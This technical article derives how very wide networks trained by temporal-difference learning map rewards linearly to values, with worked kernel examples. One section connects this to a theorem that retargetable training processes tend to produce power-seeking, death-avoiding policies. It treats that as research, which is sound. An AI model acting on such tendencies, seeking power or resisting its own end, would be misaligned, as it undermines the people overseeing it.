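# Neural tangent kernel analysis of value learning as a linear map from reward to value

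## What are value learning, the kernel regime and retargetability?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. In many of its methods, the agent estimates the value of each action in its current situation, meaning how much reward will follow, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In modern systems a neural network makes these estimates, which can depend on the network's architecture as well as on the rewards. Neural tangent kernel analysis describes that dependence mathematically for very wide networks, whose training is simple enough to solve with linear algebra. It gives the learned values as an explicit function of the rewards.

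Such a function would be useful in AI safety. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) studied training processes that a designer can redirect from one outcome to another by rearranging the rewards. They proved that for most rearrangements such a process favours the larger set of outcomes, which often means staying alive and keeping options open. Whether a real training process can be redirected in this way depends on how rewards turn into values, and values into choices. The kernel literature has formulas for the first step, but no published paper appears to connect them to the work on retargetability.

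### Values and temporal-difference learning

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ of at least 0 and below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 contributes 0.9 if it is one step away and about 0.35 if it is ten steps away.

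In a chain of two states, A and B, the policy always moves the agent from A to B, where it stays forever. The reward is 2 for a step in A and 1 for a step in B, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that starts in B receives a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that starts in A receives 2 and reaches B one step later, so its total is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.

The second sum used a shortcut, the Bellman equation:

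V(s) = r(s) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the next states that the policy and environment can lead to. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The same relation holds for Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent needs Q to compare actions when choosing between them. The algebra below uses V for brevity, but it also applies to Q if "state" is replaced with "state-action pair".

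Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the Bellman equation into an update rule for an agent that does not know the transition probabilities. After each observed move from s to s′ with reward r, the agent computes the target r + γV(s′) and moves V(s) part of the way towards it. Suppose the agent stores its values in a table that starts at zero, and moves each value halfway to its target. The move from A to B gives a target of 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2, so V(A) becomes 1. The next move, from B to B, gives a target of 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so V(B) becomes 0.5. If the agent then starts again in A, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 2.45 and V(A) rises to 1.725. The reward in B affects V(A) only through the current estimate of V(B), which is called bootstrapping. With enough repetitions, V(A) approaches 11 and V(B) approaches 10.

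With a neural network in place of the table, there is a choice to make. The natural loss is half the squared gap between target and estimate, but the target contains an estimate from the same network. Standard practice treats the target as a constant when taking the gradient, and the result is the semi-gradient update. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, write the loss as

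½ ‖ [γQ(X′)]ₛg + r − Q(X) ‖²

where X lists the state-action pairs in the data, X′ lists the pairs that follow them, and the subscript "sg" (stop-gradient) marks the part that the gradient ignores. The chain shows what the convention does. After the first move, with its gap of 2, a step of the same size along the full gradient would raise V(A) by 1 and also lower V(B) by 0.9, although the agent has not yet seen what B pays. The semi-gradient step leaves the table entry for B alone. The cost is that the update does not, in general, follow the gradient of any fixed loss, so theorems about gradient descent on a fixed loss do not carry over automatically.

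### Exact values are already linear in the reward

Write the rewards of all states as a vector r, the values as a vector V, and the next-state probabilities under the policy as a matrix P. The Bellman equation becomes V = r + γPV, and solving for V gives

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1 and every row of P adds up to 1. Tabular TD learning heads for the same answer. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe its average motion by the equation ∂V/∂t = −(I − γP)V + r, and the motion stops exactly where V satisfies the formula above.

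The inverse can be expanded as the series I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + ⋯. The entry of Pᵗ in row s and column s′ is the probability that an agent starting in s is in s′ after t steps. The corresponding entry of the inverse is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to s′ from s, where a visit t steps ahead counts as γᵗ of a visit. For the two-state chain, the expected discounted visits are:

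| Starting state | Discounted visits to A | Discounted visits to B | Value if A pays 2 and B pays 1 | Value if A pays 1 and B pays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 11 | 19 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Each row of visits adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The visits depend on the policy, the environment and the discount, and the rewards only multiply them. The values are therefore linear in the rewards, which means that multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies every value by the same constant, and adding two reward vectors adds their values.

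In the last two columns, swapping the two rewards changes the values from 11 and 10 to 19 and 20 instead of just swapping them. This is because an agent in this chain spends nearly all its discounted time in B wherever it starts. So states are not interchangeable even when the values are exact and no neural network is involved.

This linear relation holds only for a fixed policy. An agent that acts on its values may change its policy when the rewards change, which changes P. The formula also assumes a table with a separate entry for every state. A network shares its parameters across states, so correcting the value at one state also changes the values at others. Lyle and colleagues call this effect interference, and a kernel can be used to measure it.

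### Kernels and the neural tangent kernel

A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) of two inputs whose matrix of values on any finite set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues. People often interpret it as a measure of similarity. For learning, Lyle and colleagues interpret it more exactly as a measure of how far an update at one state moves the value at another, whether or not the two values were close to begin with.

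Kernel regression uses such a function to predict the label of a new input x from training inputs X with labels y:

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and each training input, and K(X, X) is the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs. Suppose there are two training inputs, a and b. Each has kernel value 1 with itself, and the kernel value between them is 0.5. A new input c has kernel value 0.9 with a and 0.6 with b. The formula then gives f(c) = 0.8 y(a) + 0.2 y(b), where y(a) and y(b) are the training labels. If the labels are 2 and 1, the prediction is 1.8, and if they are swapped, it is 1.2. The weights 0.8 and 0.2 depend only on the inputs and the kernel, so the prediction is linear in the labels. At the training input a, the weights are 1 and 0, so the prediction is y(a).

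A neural network has a kernel of its own. Let f(x; θ) be its output at x with parameters θ, and let ∇f(x) be the vector of derivatives of that output with respect to every parameter. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two such vectors:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)ᵀ ∇f(x′)

To see where it comes from, take one small gradient step of size η on the squared error at x′, where the label exceeds the output by e. The parameters move by η e ∇f(x′). The output at any other input x then moves by about ∇f(x)ᵀ times that change, which is η e Θ(x, x′). With many training inputs and vanishingly small steps, the outputs follow

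∂f(x)/∂t = Θ(x, X) (y − f(X))

This holds for any differentiable network. But Θ depends on the parameters, which change throughout training, so in general the equation has no usable solution.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the NTK and proved that, as the hidden layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, the kernel at random initialisation converges to a deterministic limit and stays there during training. The limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. With Θ constant, the equation for the outputs is linear and easy to solve. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, gave the solution for squared loss. Averaged over random initialisations, the network at the end of training is the kernel regression above with Θ in place of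 K. A single network also has an offset that comes from its random initial function and doesn't depend on the labels.

Why would the kernel stand still while the network learns? Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, work through a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(w; x) = (1/√m) Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢ x)

The output weights vᵢ are fixed at +1 or −1, σ is a smooth activation function, and training adjusts the wᵢ. Each wᵢ moves by an amount of order 1/√m. To first order, one neuron then changes the output by about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m, and m neurons pulling the same way produce a change of order 1, which is enough to fit the data. Changes in the gradients, and so in the kernel, come from second-order terms. In the output these are of order 1/√m × (1/√m)² for each neuron, and m of them add up to only 1/√m. For all weights w within a distance R of the starting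 point w₀, the bound is

|Θ at w − Θ at w₀| = O(R/√m)

A network a hundred times as wide has a bound a tenth as large. Lee and colleagues proved the same rate for deep networks throughout training, given squared loss, a small enough learning rate and a limiting kernel with no zero eigenvalue on the data. They also trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits, and found that the kernel changed less than the bound allows, by an amount closer to 1/m.

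Researchers disagree about what causes this. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, used "lazy training" for any case where a model behaves throughout training like its linear approximation at the start. They attributed it to scale. If the output of almost any model is multiplied by a large factor, and the initial output is near zero, training becomes lazy, even if the model is not wide or not a neural network. Liu and colleagues reply that rescaling is not what makes ordinary wide networks lazy. These networks have an initial error of order 1, and the total distance their weights travel does not shrink with width. Their curvature does shrink, but only for some architectures. If a non-linear function is applied to the output of the same network, the kernel changes by an amount of order 1 at any width, even when the weights move exactly as before.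 This counterexample seems to rule out explanations based on small weight movements alone. It matters little for value learning, where networks usually end in a linear layer. A fixed kernel gives the same linear behaviour whatever the cause, and this is usually called the "kernel regime" or "lazy regime".

The kernel regime is an idealisation. Chizat and colleagues found that standard convolutional networks for image recognition perform worse when forced into it, and they doubt that it explains the success of deep learning on hard tasks. It is attractive because one can solve it exactly and then ask what real networks do differently.

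The kernel analysis can also apply to TD learning, even though TD learning does not descend a fixed loss. The second theorem of Jacot and colleagues allows any training direction, even one that depends on another network, as long as its total size over training stays bounded. Bootstrapped targets give such a direction if the TD errors do not diverge. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) adapted the argument to Q-learning with changing batches of data and periodically frozen targets. Zanger and colleagues obtained a closed form for wide networks after TD training, which is again linear in the rewards.

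### Retargetability and the counting theorem

The safety theorems start from a much simpler decision. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a moment in the video game Pac-Man when moving left ends in death by a ghost and moving right lets the agent reach a cherry or an apple. In this simplified example, these are the only three possible outcomes. The agent assigns a utility to each and brings about the one with the highest.

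A permutation of three utilities, say 10, 5 and 0, changes only which outcome receives which number. The orbit of a utility vector is the set of all vectors we can get by permuting it. With three different numbers, the orbit has six members.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Outcome chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
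| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

The agent chooses death in two cases and survives in four. This ratio comes only from the number of outcomes on each side, one on the left and two on the right, because each outcome has the highest number equally often.

To generalise, let θ be whatever parameter the designer can set. In Pac-Man it is the utility vector, and in reinforcement learning it can be the reward function. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the process ends in A when the parameter is θ. Say that θ favours A if f(A | θ) is greater than f(B | θ), and favours B if it is smaller.

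The process is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ turns every parameter favouring A into one favouring B. In Pac-Man, with A as death and B as the two fruits, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry is such a permutation, because if death had the highest utility before the swap, the cherry has it afterwards. Simple retargetability implies that in every orbit at least as many members favour B as favour A, because φ maps each member that favours A to a different member that favours B.

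Multiple retargetability is the version with numbers. The process is retargetable from A to B via n permutations if, for each orbit, one can find permutations φ₁ to φₙ that meet three conditions for every member θ that favours A:

1. Each of the rearranged parameters φ₁·θ to φₙ·θ favours B.
2. Each of them is a parameter that the designer is allowed to set.
3. Different permutations never lead to the same place: φᵢ·θ never equals φⱼ·θ′ when i and j differ, for any θ′ in the orbit that favours A.

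By Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem, every orbit then has at least n times as many members favouring B as favouring A. This is because each of the n permutations carries the members favouring A to an equally large group favouring B, and by the third condition these groups do not overlap. Among members that favour one side or the other, the share favouring B is therefore at least n/(n + 1). In Pac-Man, n is 2. Swapping death with the cherry turns the two death rows into the two cherry rows, and swapping death with the apple turns them into the two apple rows, so the share favouring B is four out of six.

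A 2021 theorem covered only agents with optimal policies. The newer theorem does not assume optimality, and Turner and Tadepalli give examples of decision rules that are far from optimal. One rule takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. It is retargetable because swapping 1 with any other number changes the result. A rule that picks an outcome at random is trivially retargetable because no parameter makes it favour death. A rule that chooses death for every parameter is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

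The link between retargetability, a property of the training process, and power-seeking, a property of the resulting policy, depends on which sets are large. Under the paper's definition, a trained policy seeks power when its actions lead to states with high optimal value, averaged over a wide range of reward functions. States from which the agent can reach many others tend to have a high average, whereas a dead agent can't reach any other states.

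The count behind "most" gives each member of an orbit equal weight, but designers do not draw their reward functions at random from an orbit. The claim also requires showing that a given training process is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli argue semi-formally that reinforcement learning is, using the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as their example, and they expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable.

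The property was easy to check in Pac-Man. The rule "take the outcome with the largest number" treats all three outcomes alike, so when two utilities are swapped, the choice changes with them. With a trained network, the choice depends on values learned from rewards, and these may weight the rewards unevenly. In the two-state chain, even the exact values gave far more weight to the reward in B than to the reward in A, and the kernel regression gave one label four times the weight of the other. With weights this uneven, swapping two rewards may not change the chosen action, and the pairing behind the theorem then fails for that swap. It is therefore unclear whether a trained network keeps the symmetry that the counting argument requires.

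## Why is the value learned by a very wide network a linear function of the reward?

Exact values are linear in the reward because the expected discounted visits do not depend on it. Similarly, each value that a very wide network learns is a linear combination of the observed rewards, apart from an offset left by the random starting weights. The coefficients depend only on the data, the discount and the neural tangent kernel.

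### From the TD loss to the final values

Suppose the data contain n transitions. Transition i starts from a state-action pair xᵢ, pays a reward rᵢ and leads to a next pair x′ᵢ, whose action comes from the policy. As before, X lists the starting pairs, X′ the next pairs and r the rewards. Let f(x) be the network's estimate at any pair x, and f(X) the column of its estimates at the starting pairs. The TD errors form the column

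δ = r + γ f(X′) − f(X)

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. On the semi-gradient loss, it changes the parameters θ at the rate

dθ/dt = ∇f(X) δ

where ∇f(X) has one column of derivatives for each transition. The semi-gradient leaves out the gradient at the next pairs. A learning rate would only change the unit of time, so it is set to 1 here. By the chain rule, the estimate at any pair x, whether or not x is in the data, changes at the rate

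df(x)/dt = Θ(x, X) [r + γ f(X′) − f(X)]

This is the earlier regression equation with the fixed labels y replaced by the moving targets r + γf(X′).

In an infinitely wide network Θ stays constant. The TD errors change from moment to moment, but they always act on f(x) through the same n kernel values in Θ(x, X), so the total change in f(x) is a combination of those values:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) c

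Here f₀ is the network's initial function and c is a column vector of length n. Each cᵢ is the TD error on transition i, summed over all of training.

This form supplies something that the Bellman equation alone does not. When training ends, the TD errors are zero, so f(X) = r + γf(X′). That is n equations, but X′ may contain pairs that are not in X, and then there are more than n unknown values. Writing f in terms of c leaves exactly n unknowns. With f(X) and f(X′) in this form, the equation for c is

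dc/dt = r + γ f₀(X′) − f₀(X) − Δ c,  where Δ = Θ(X, X) − γ Θ(X′, X)

Entry (i, j) of Θ(X′, X) is the kernel value between the next pair x′ᵢ and the starting pair xⱼ. An update on transition j raises the estimate at xᵢ in proportion to Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ), but it also raises the target for xᵢ in proportion to γΘ(x′ᵢ, xⱼ). Entry (i, j) of Δ is the difference, Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ) − γΘ(x′ᵢ, xⱼ), which determines how far the update closes the gap between estimate and target on transition i. Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls Δ the "temporal difference neural tangent kernel", although it is not symmetric and so is not a kernel in the usual sense.

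Setting dc/dt to zero gives c = Δ⁻¹[r + γf₀(X′) − f₀(X)]. The final estimate is therefore

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Δ⁻¹ [r + γ f₀(X′) − f₀(X)]

Zanger and colleagues reached this expression by a slightly different route. They solved for the TD errors over time, which shrink as e^(−Δt) times their initial values, and integrated. Under the usual random initialisation f₀ averages to zero at every input, so the mean over initialisations is

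E[f∞(x)] = Θ(x, X) [Θ(X, X) − γ Θ(X′, X)]⁻¹ r

Everything to the left of r is the reward-to-value map M. It has one row for each pair whose value we want and one column for each observed transition:

M = Θ(X_T, X) [Θ(X, X) − γ Θ(X′, X)]⁻¹

where X_T lists the pairs of interest. The entry of M for pair x and transition j is the amount by which the final value at x rises if rⱼ rises by 1. If γ is 0, M reduces to the weights of ordinary kernel regression with the rewards as labels.

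### A worked example

In the two-state chain used earlier, A leads to B, B leads to itself and γ is 0.9. There is only one action, so states can stand in for state-action pairs. The data contain one transition from each state. As in the regression example, each state has kernel value 1 with itself, and the kernel value between A and B is 0.5.

Θ(X, X) has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Both transitions end in B, so both rows of Θ(X′, X) are (0.5, 1). Then Δ = Θ(X, X) − 0.9 Θ(X′, X) has rows (0.55, −0.40) and (0.05, 0.10). The negative entry means that an update on the transition from B makes the error at A worse, because it raises the estimate at A by 0.5 units but the target for A by 0.9.

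A third state, C, is not in the data. It has kernel value 0.9 with A and 0.6 with B. Multiplying (0.9, 0.6) by the inverse of Δ gives the row of M for C:

V(C) = 0.8 r(A) + 9.2 r(B)

If the reward is 2 at A and 1 at B, the learned value at C is 10.8. Swapping the two rewards changes it to 19.2. For A and B themselves, the kernel cancels out, so their rows of M are the exact discounted visit counts, (1, 9) and (0, 10).

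For C, plain kernel regression gave A's reward four times the weight of B's, because C is more similar to A. Bootstrapping shifts nearly all the weight to B's reward, because an agent in this chain ends up in B. So a reward can have a large weight in M even if its state isn't similar to the one being valued.

### The offset and the spread between networks

A single network does not have exactly the mean value. The terms in f₀ leave an offset:

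offset(x) = f₀(x) + M(x) [γ f₀(X′) − f₀(X)]

where M(x) is the row of M for x. In the example, the offset at C works out as f₀(C) − 0.8 f₀(A) − 0.2 f₀(B). If the initial outputs at A, B and C happen to be 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the offset is −0.26, and the network values C at 10.54 instead of 10.8. Doubling both rewards gives 21.34, which is not twice 10.54. The value learned by one network is therefore affine in the reward, meaning linear plus a constant, and only the average over initialisations is strictly linear.

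The constant offset is the same for every reward vector. If two networks start from identical weights and train on the same transitions with rewards r₁ and r₂, their final values differ by exactly M(r₁ − r₂). So even in a single network, the effect of a change in the reward is linear. But the offset can determine which of two actions has the higher value when their reward-dependent values are close, and it matters more when the rewards are small.

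Theorem 1 of Zanger and colleagues gives the distribution of the final values over random initialisations. It is Gaussian, with mean Mr. The spread comes entirely from the offset, which is a linear combination of initial outputs, and in an infinitely wide network those outputs are jointly Gaussian. Let κ(x, x′) be the covariance of the initial outputs at x and x′. It is a different kernel from Θ. With

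Λ(x) = κ(X, x) − γ κ(X′, x)

the variance of the final value at x is

κ(x, x) − 2 M(x) Λ(x) + M(x) S M(x)ᵀ

where S is the covariance matrix of f₀(X) − γf₀(X′). The first term is the variance before training, and the other two account for how training reacts to the initial function. There is no r anywhere in the expression. If, for illustration, κ has the same numerical values as Θ in the example and κ(C, C) is 1, the standard deviation at C is 0.4. It stays at 0.4 if the rewards become a hundred times larger. At A and B it is zero, since the data fix their values completely.

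When wide networks trained on the same data disagree, the size of the disagreement depends on what the data covers, not on the rewards. Some exploration methods add a multiple of this spread to each value as a bonus, to draw the agent towards actions it has little data on. In the wide limit, the value plus this bonus is still affine in the reward, because the bonus does not depend on the reward.

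Zanger and colleagues used the formula to measure the spread without training many networks. They fix a random network g and train a second network u on the artificial reward g(x) − γg(x′), for which g is an exact solution of the Bellman equation. Substituting this reward into the expression for f∞ gives an error after training, u − g, that has the same form as the offset, with u₀ − g in place of f₀. Since u₀ and g are independent and have the same distribution, the error has twice the variance of the offset. Half the expected squared error therefore equals the variance across an ensemble.

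### What the derivation assumes

The formula for M depends on five conditions.

- The network is infinitely wide. At finite width the kernel drifts during training. The drift depends on the TD errors and so on the rewards, which means that the weights in M would themselves change with r.
- Training is gradient flow on the squared TD error over the whole dataset, and it continues until the errors vanish.
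- The data are fixed. An agent that collects its own data may visit different pairs under different rewards, and this changes X and X′.
- The policy is fixed, as for exact values. Here it enters through the actions in X′.
- The matrix Δ is invertible, so that there is exactly one solution for c. Its eigenvalues must also have positive real parts, or training will not in general reach that solution and may diverge.

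In the example, the eigenvalues of Δ are 0.5 and 0.15, so the last condition holds. Zanger and colleagues assume the somewhat stronger condition that Δ is positive definite. They point out that this is harder to satisfy than the corresponding condition in ordinary regression, because it depends on the transitions and the discount as well as the kernel.

Invertibility also rules out repeated starting pairs, because two identical entries in X give Δ two identical columns. If the dataset has repeats because the same action in the same state leads to different next states, we can merge them into one row by averaging their rewards and their next-state kernel values. The fixed point is still linear in the rewards.

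### The same formula in older kernel methods

The formula for M is older than the neural tangent kernel. Taylor and Parr (2009), in *Kernelized Value Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived

V(s) = k(s)ᵀ (K − γK′)⁻¹ r

where k(s) holds the kernel values between s and the sampled states, K holds those among the sampled states, and K′ holds those between the next states and the sampled states. With Θ as the kernel, this is the mean value of the wide network.

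Taylor and Parr did not train anything by TD learning. They used kernel regression to build a model of the environment, and then calculated the values within that model. The predicted reward at s is k(s)ᵀK⁻¹r. The model does not predict the next state itself, but predicts its kernel values as k(s)ᵀK⁻¹K′. Repeating the prediction and adding up the discounted rewards gives the series

V(s) = k(s)ᵀ [I + γK⁻¹K′ + γ²(K⁻¹K′)² + ⋯] K⁻¹ r

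which sums to the formula above. In the example, the model predicts a reward at C of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Because both observed transitions lead to B, it also predicts that C leads to B, which has value 10. The result is 1.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.8, as before. So although TD learning is usually described as model-free, an infinitely wide network ends up with the values that it would get by planning in a kernel-regression model of its data.

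On this reading, the learned value of an unseen state can also be wrong for two reasons: an error in the predicted reward or an error in the predicted transition. Taylor and Parr proved that the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, is the reward error plus the effect of the transition error. Suppose C actually gives a reward of 3 and leads to A. Its true value is 3 + 0.9 × 11 = 12.9, which is 2.1 above the learned value. Of that 2.1, 1.2 comes from the reward error and 0.9 from the transition error.

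A second line of work reached similar formulas from probability theory. Engel, Mannor and Meir (2005), in *Reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes*, treated the unknown value function as a Gaussian process. This is a random function whose values at any set of states are jointly Gaussian, with a covariance K that the designer chooses. Each observed reward is then a noisy measurement of the difference between two values:

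r = HV + N

Row i of H has a 1 for the state at step i and −γ for the state at step i + 1, and N is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. Conditioning on the rewards gives a posterior, the distribution of the values in light of the data. Its mean and variance at x are

mean = k(x)ᵀ Hᵀ (H K Hᵀ + Σ)⁻¹ r

variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ Hᵀ (H K Hᵀ + Σ)⁻¹ H k(x)

Again the mean is linear in the rewards and the variance does not contain them.

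The choice of Σ affects what the method estimates. In 2003, Engel and colleagues used independent noise at each step, which is strictly correct only if the transitions are deterministic. Their 2005 version uses correlated noise, with Σ = σ²HHᵀ. They showed that for a complete episode this amounts to ordinary Gaussian-process regression with each state labelled by the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it. They assumed that these sums vary independently around their means, which is not true in general for states on the same trajectory.

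Taylor and Parr proved that the Gaussian-process mean, their own model-based formula and two other kernel methods are the same apart from regularisation, which adds terms to K to reduce overfitting. For example, when the same matrix Σ regularises both the reward model and the transition model, the value becomes k(s)ᵀ(K + Σ − γK′)⁻¹r. Such regularisation changes M but keeps the map linear, provided it isn't tuned to the rewards. All these results are for a fixed policy.

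Duan, Wang and Wainwright (2021), in *Optimal policy evaluation using kernel-based temporal difference methods*, studied how accurate a regularised estimator of this family is with a limited sample. They expressed the squared error in terms of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. In earlier worst-case theory, the error grows as the cube of the horizon. They found that only models with a finite number of parameters, or close to it, can reach that rate. For one richer class of kernels, the error grows as the horizon to the power 8/3, and they proved that no method can do better on the hardest problems in the class. So when the discount is close to 1, the learned values can be far from the true ones even if they are exactly linear in the reward.

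### Where the Bayesian and neural versions differ

In equating Gaussian-process TD with the other methods, Taylor and Parr assume that the trajectory ends in an absorbing state, after which there is no more reward. This makes H a square matrix. Without this assumption, the two formulas can disagree even when there is no noise.

The smallest case is a single transition from A to B with reward r and no data on what follows B. With the same kernel values as before, the wide network learns V(A) = r/0.55, or about 1.82r, and V(B) = 0.91r. The noise-free Gaussian-process mean is V(A) = 0.60r and V(B) = −0.44r. Both pairs satisfy the only available Bellman equation, V(A) = r + 0.9V(B). They differ because the Gaussian-process mean is the result of training on the full gradient, starting from zero. The full gradient reduces the Bellman error partly by lowering the estimate at B, whereas the semi-gradient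 raises that estimate through B's similarity to A.

The predictive and posterior variances also differ, which matters to anyone who uses disagreement among networks to measure uncertainty. The predictive variance is the spread across trained networks, as in Theorem 1 of Zanger and colleagues. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that a Bayesian with a Gaussian-process prior would have after seeing the data. The two also differ for wide networks in supervised learning, but there are known ways to reconcile them. *An NTK Theory Approach to UCB Estimation in Semi-gradient TD Learning* (Wu, van der Vaart and colleagues, 2026) extends the kernel theory to regularised semi-gradient TD and shows that no such reconciliation is possible for semi-gradient TD.

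Their proof is more general, but the single transition illustrates the problem. In noise-free regression, the posterior variance and the predictive variance agree if the initial outputs have covariance Θ. With the same choice here, the posterior variance at A is about 0.67, while the predictive variance is about 2.01. The variance before training was 1, so training on this transition made the networks disagree more, while a Bayesian would have become more certain.

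Wu and colleagues therefore derived an upper confidence bound on the value function directly, rather than from the posterior variance, and showed that a neural network can estimate it. An upper confidence bound is an optimistic estimate that an agent can use to decide what to explore. The mean is still linear despite the discrepancy, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat M as the posterior mean of a Bayesian agent, even though the formulas look alike.

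### Proofs that wide networks converge

The derivation of M assumed that the kernel stays constant, but under TD learning its constancy depends on the total size of the TD errors staying bounded. Zanger and colleagues argue that if Δ is positive definite, the TD errors shrink exponentially, so their total over all time is finite. However, they calculate these errors for the linearised network, whose kernel is constant by construction, so their argument assumes part of what it is meant to prove.

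Agazzi and Lu (2019), in *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*, avoid this circularity in a somewhat different setting. They make a smooth model lazy by multiplying its output by a large factor α, following the rescaling that Chizat and colleagues described, so the model need not be a wide network. As long as the parameters stay within a small ball around their initial values, the model's gradients hardly change, so the error shrinks almost as it would in a linear model. Because the error shrinks exponentially, the parameters move only a short distance, of order 1/α if the initial output is small enough, and never leave the ball.

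Agazzi and Lu assume that the policy is fixed and that the data come from its stationary distribution, the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. They also average out the randomness of individual samples. In their strongest theorem, the set of states is finite, the model is flexible enough to adjust each state's value independently, and training converges exponentially to the exact value function. They concede that having more parameters than states is unrealistic in applications such as Go. For smaller models that start at zero, they prove convergence to a nearby fixed point. For the simplest form of TD learning, the error at this fixed point is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error of the best linear approximation, plus a term of order 1/α.

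The Bellman update shrinks errors under the stationary distribution. Averaging a function over the next state cannot increase its mean square, because the next state has the same distribution as the current one. Multiplying by γ then reduces the difference between any two value functions by at least that factor. This is not guaranteed for data from another policy, so the formula of Zanger and colleagues, which allows any fixed dataset, needs a separate condition on Δ.

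The smallest α for which Agazzi and Lu's theorem guarantees convergence grows in proportion to the size of the true value function, so a model that is lazy for one reward function may not be lazy for another that is a hundred times larger. But permuting the rewards does not change the largest absolute reward, and no value can exceed that reward divided by 1 − γ. The theorem therefore covers every reward function in an orbit with the same α, provided it is sufficiently large.

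Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, proved convergence for networks of finite width that learn from random samples. Their main theorem is for a network with one hidden layer of m rectified linear units, in which training adjusts only the input weights. They assume that samples are independent draws from the policy's stationary distribution and that inputs do not concentrate where the units switch on and off. If an update takes the weights more than a distance B from their starting point, the algorithm moves them back within that distance. The appendices extend the analysis to deeper networks and to samples from a single trajectory.

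Under these assumptions, the mean squared difference between the learned function and the solution for the linearised network has an upper bound with two parts. One falls as 1/√T with the number of updates T. The other comes from the network's finite width m and falls as slowly as m^(−1/4), so making it ten times smaller requires a network ten thousand times as wide. If the true value function is among those that the linearised network can represent, the learned values approach it as T and m grow.

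The learned values are linear in the reward only while the unconstrained solution lies inside the ball. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant multiplies the distance that the weights must travel to reach that solution by about the same factor. If this puts the solution outside the ball, the algorithm stops at the boundary and linearity fails. Cai and colleagues also proved convergence for Q-learning, where the target uses the action with the highest estimate, but they needed what they call a strong additional assumption about the exploration policy.

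All of these guarantees are for networks that stay close to their linearisation. Agazzi and Lu also studied the mean-field regime, a different way of scaling a wide network in which the weights move enough to change the features. They proved that, under some technical conditions, any stationary point of training in this regime gives the exact values, but they did not prove that training reaches one. In *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, Settai (2026) has since proved convergence for a noisy version of the algorithm in two-layer networks. If a mean-field network reaches the exact values, its values are also linear in the reward, because exact values always are. But its kernel changes during training, so the formula for M does not give its values at states outside the data.

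## When does the kernel affect the final values at all?

The kernel appears in both factors of the map M = Θ(X_T, X) [Θ(X, X) − γΘ(X′, X)]⁻¹. But in the two-state chain, the learned values at A and B were exact even though the kernel values were arbitrary. Whether the kernel cancels depends mainly on whether the pairs that the agent moves to in the data are also pairs that it has moved from.

### Full coverage cancels the kernel on the data

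Suppose every next pair in X′ also appears in X as the start of a transition. This is full coverage. Let Π be the matrix whose row i has a 1 in the column of the transition that starts from x′ᵢ, and 0 elsewhere. Row i of Θ(X′, X) lists the kernel values between x′ᵢ and all the training inputs. Since x′ᵢ is itself a training input, the same list is already a row of Θ(X, X), and Π selects it:

Θ(X′, X) = Π Θ(X, X)

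It follows that Δ = (I − γΠ) Θ(X, X). If Θ(X, X) is invertible, the mean learned values on the data are

Θ(X, X) Δ⁻¹ r = Θ(X, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − γΠ)⁻¹ r = (I − γΠ)⁻¹ r

This is the formula for exact values, with Π as the transition matrix.

Counting equations gives the same result. Under full coverage, the n Bellman equations that hold at the end of training contain n unknown values and have one solution. If training converges, it reaches that solution with any kernel that can fit n arbitrary numbers. In the chain, the learned values are still 11 and 10 when the kernel value between A and B is raised from 0.5 to 0.99. The offset also vanishes on the data because f₀(X′) = Πf₀(X) makes the f₀ terms cancel, so the spread between networks was zero at A and B.

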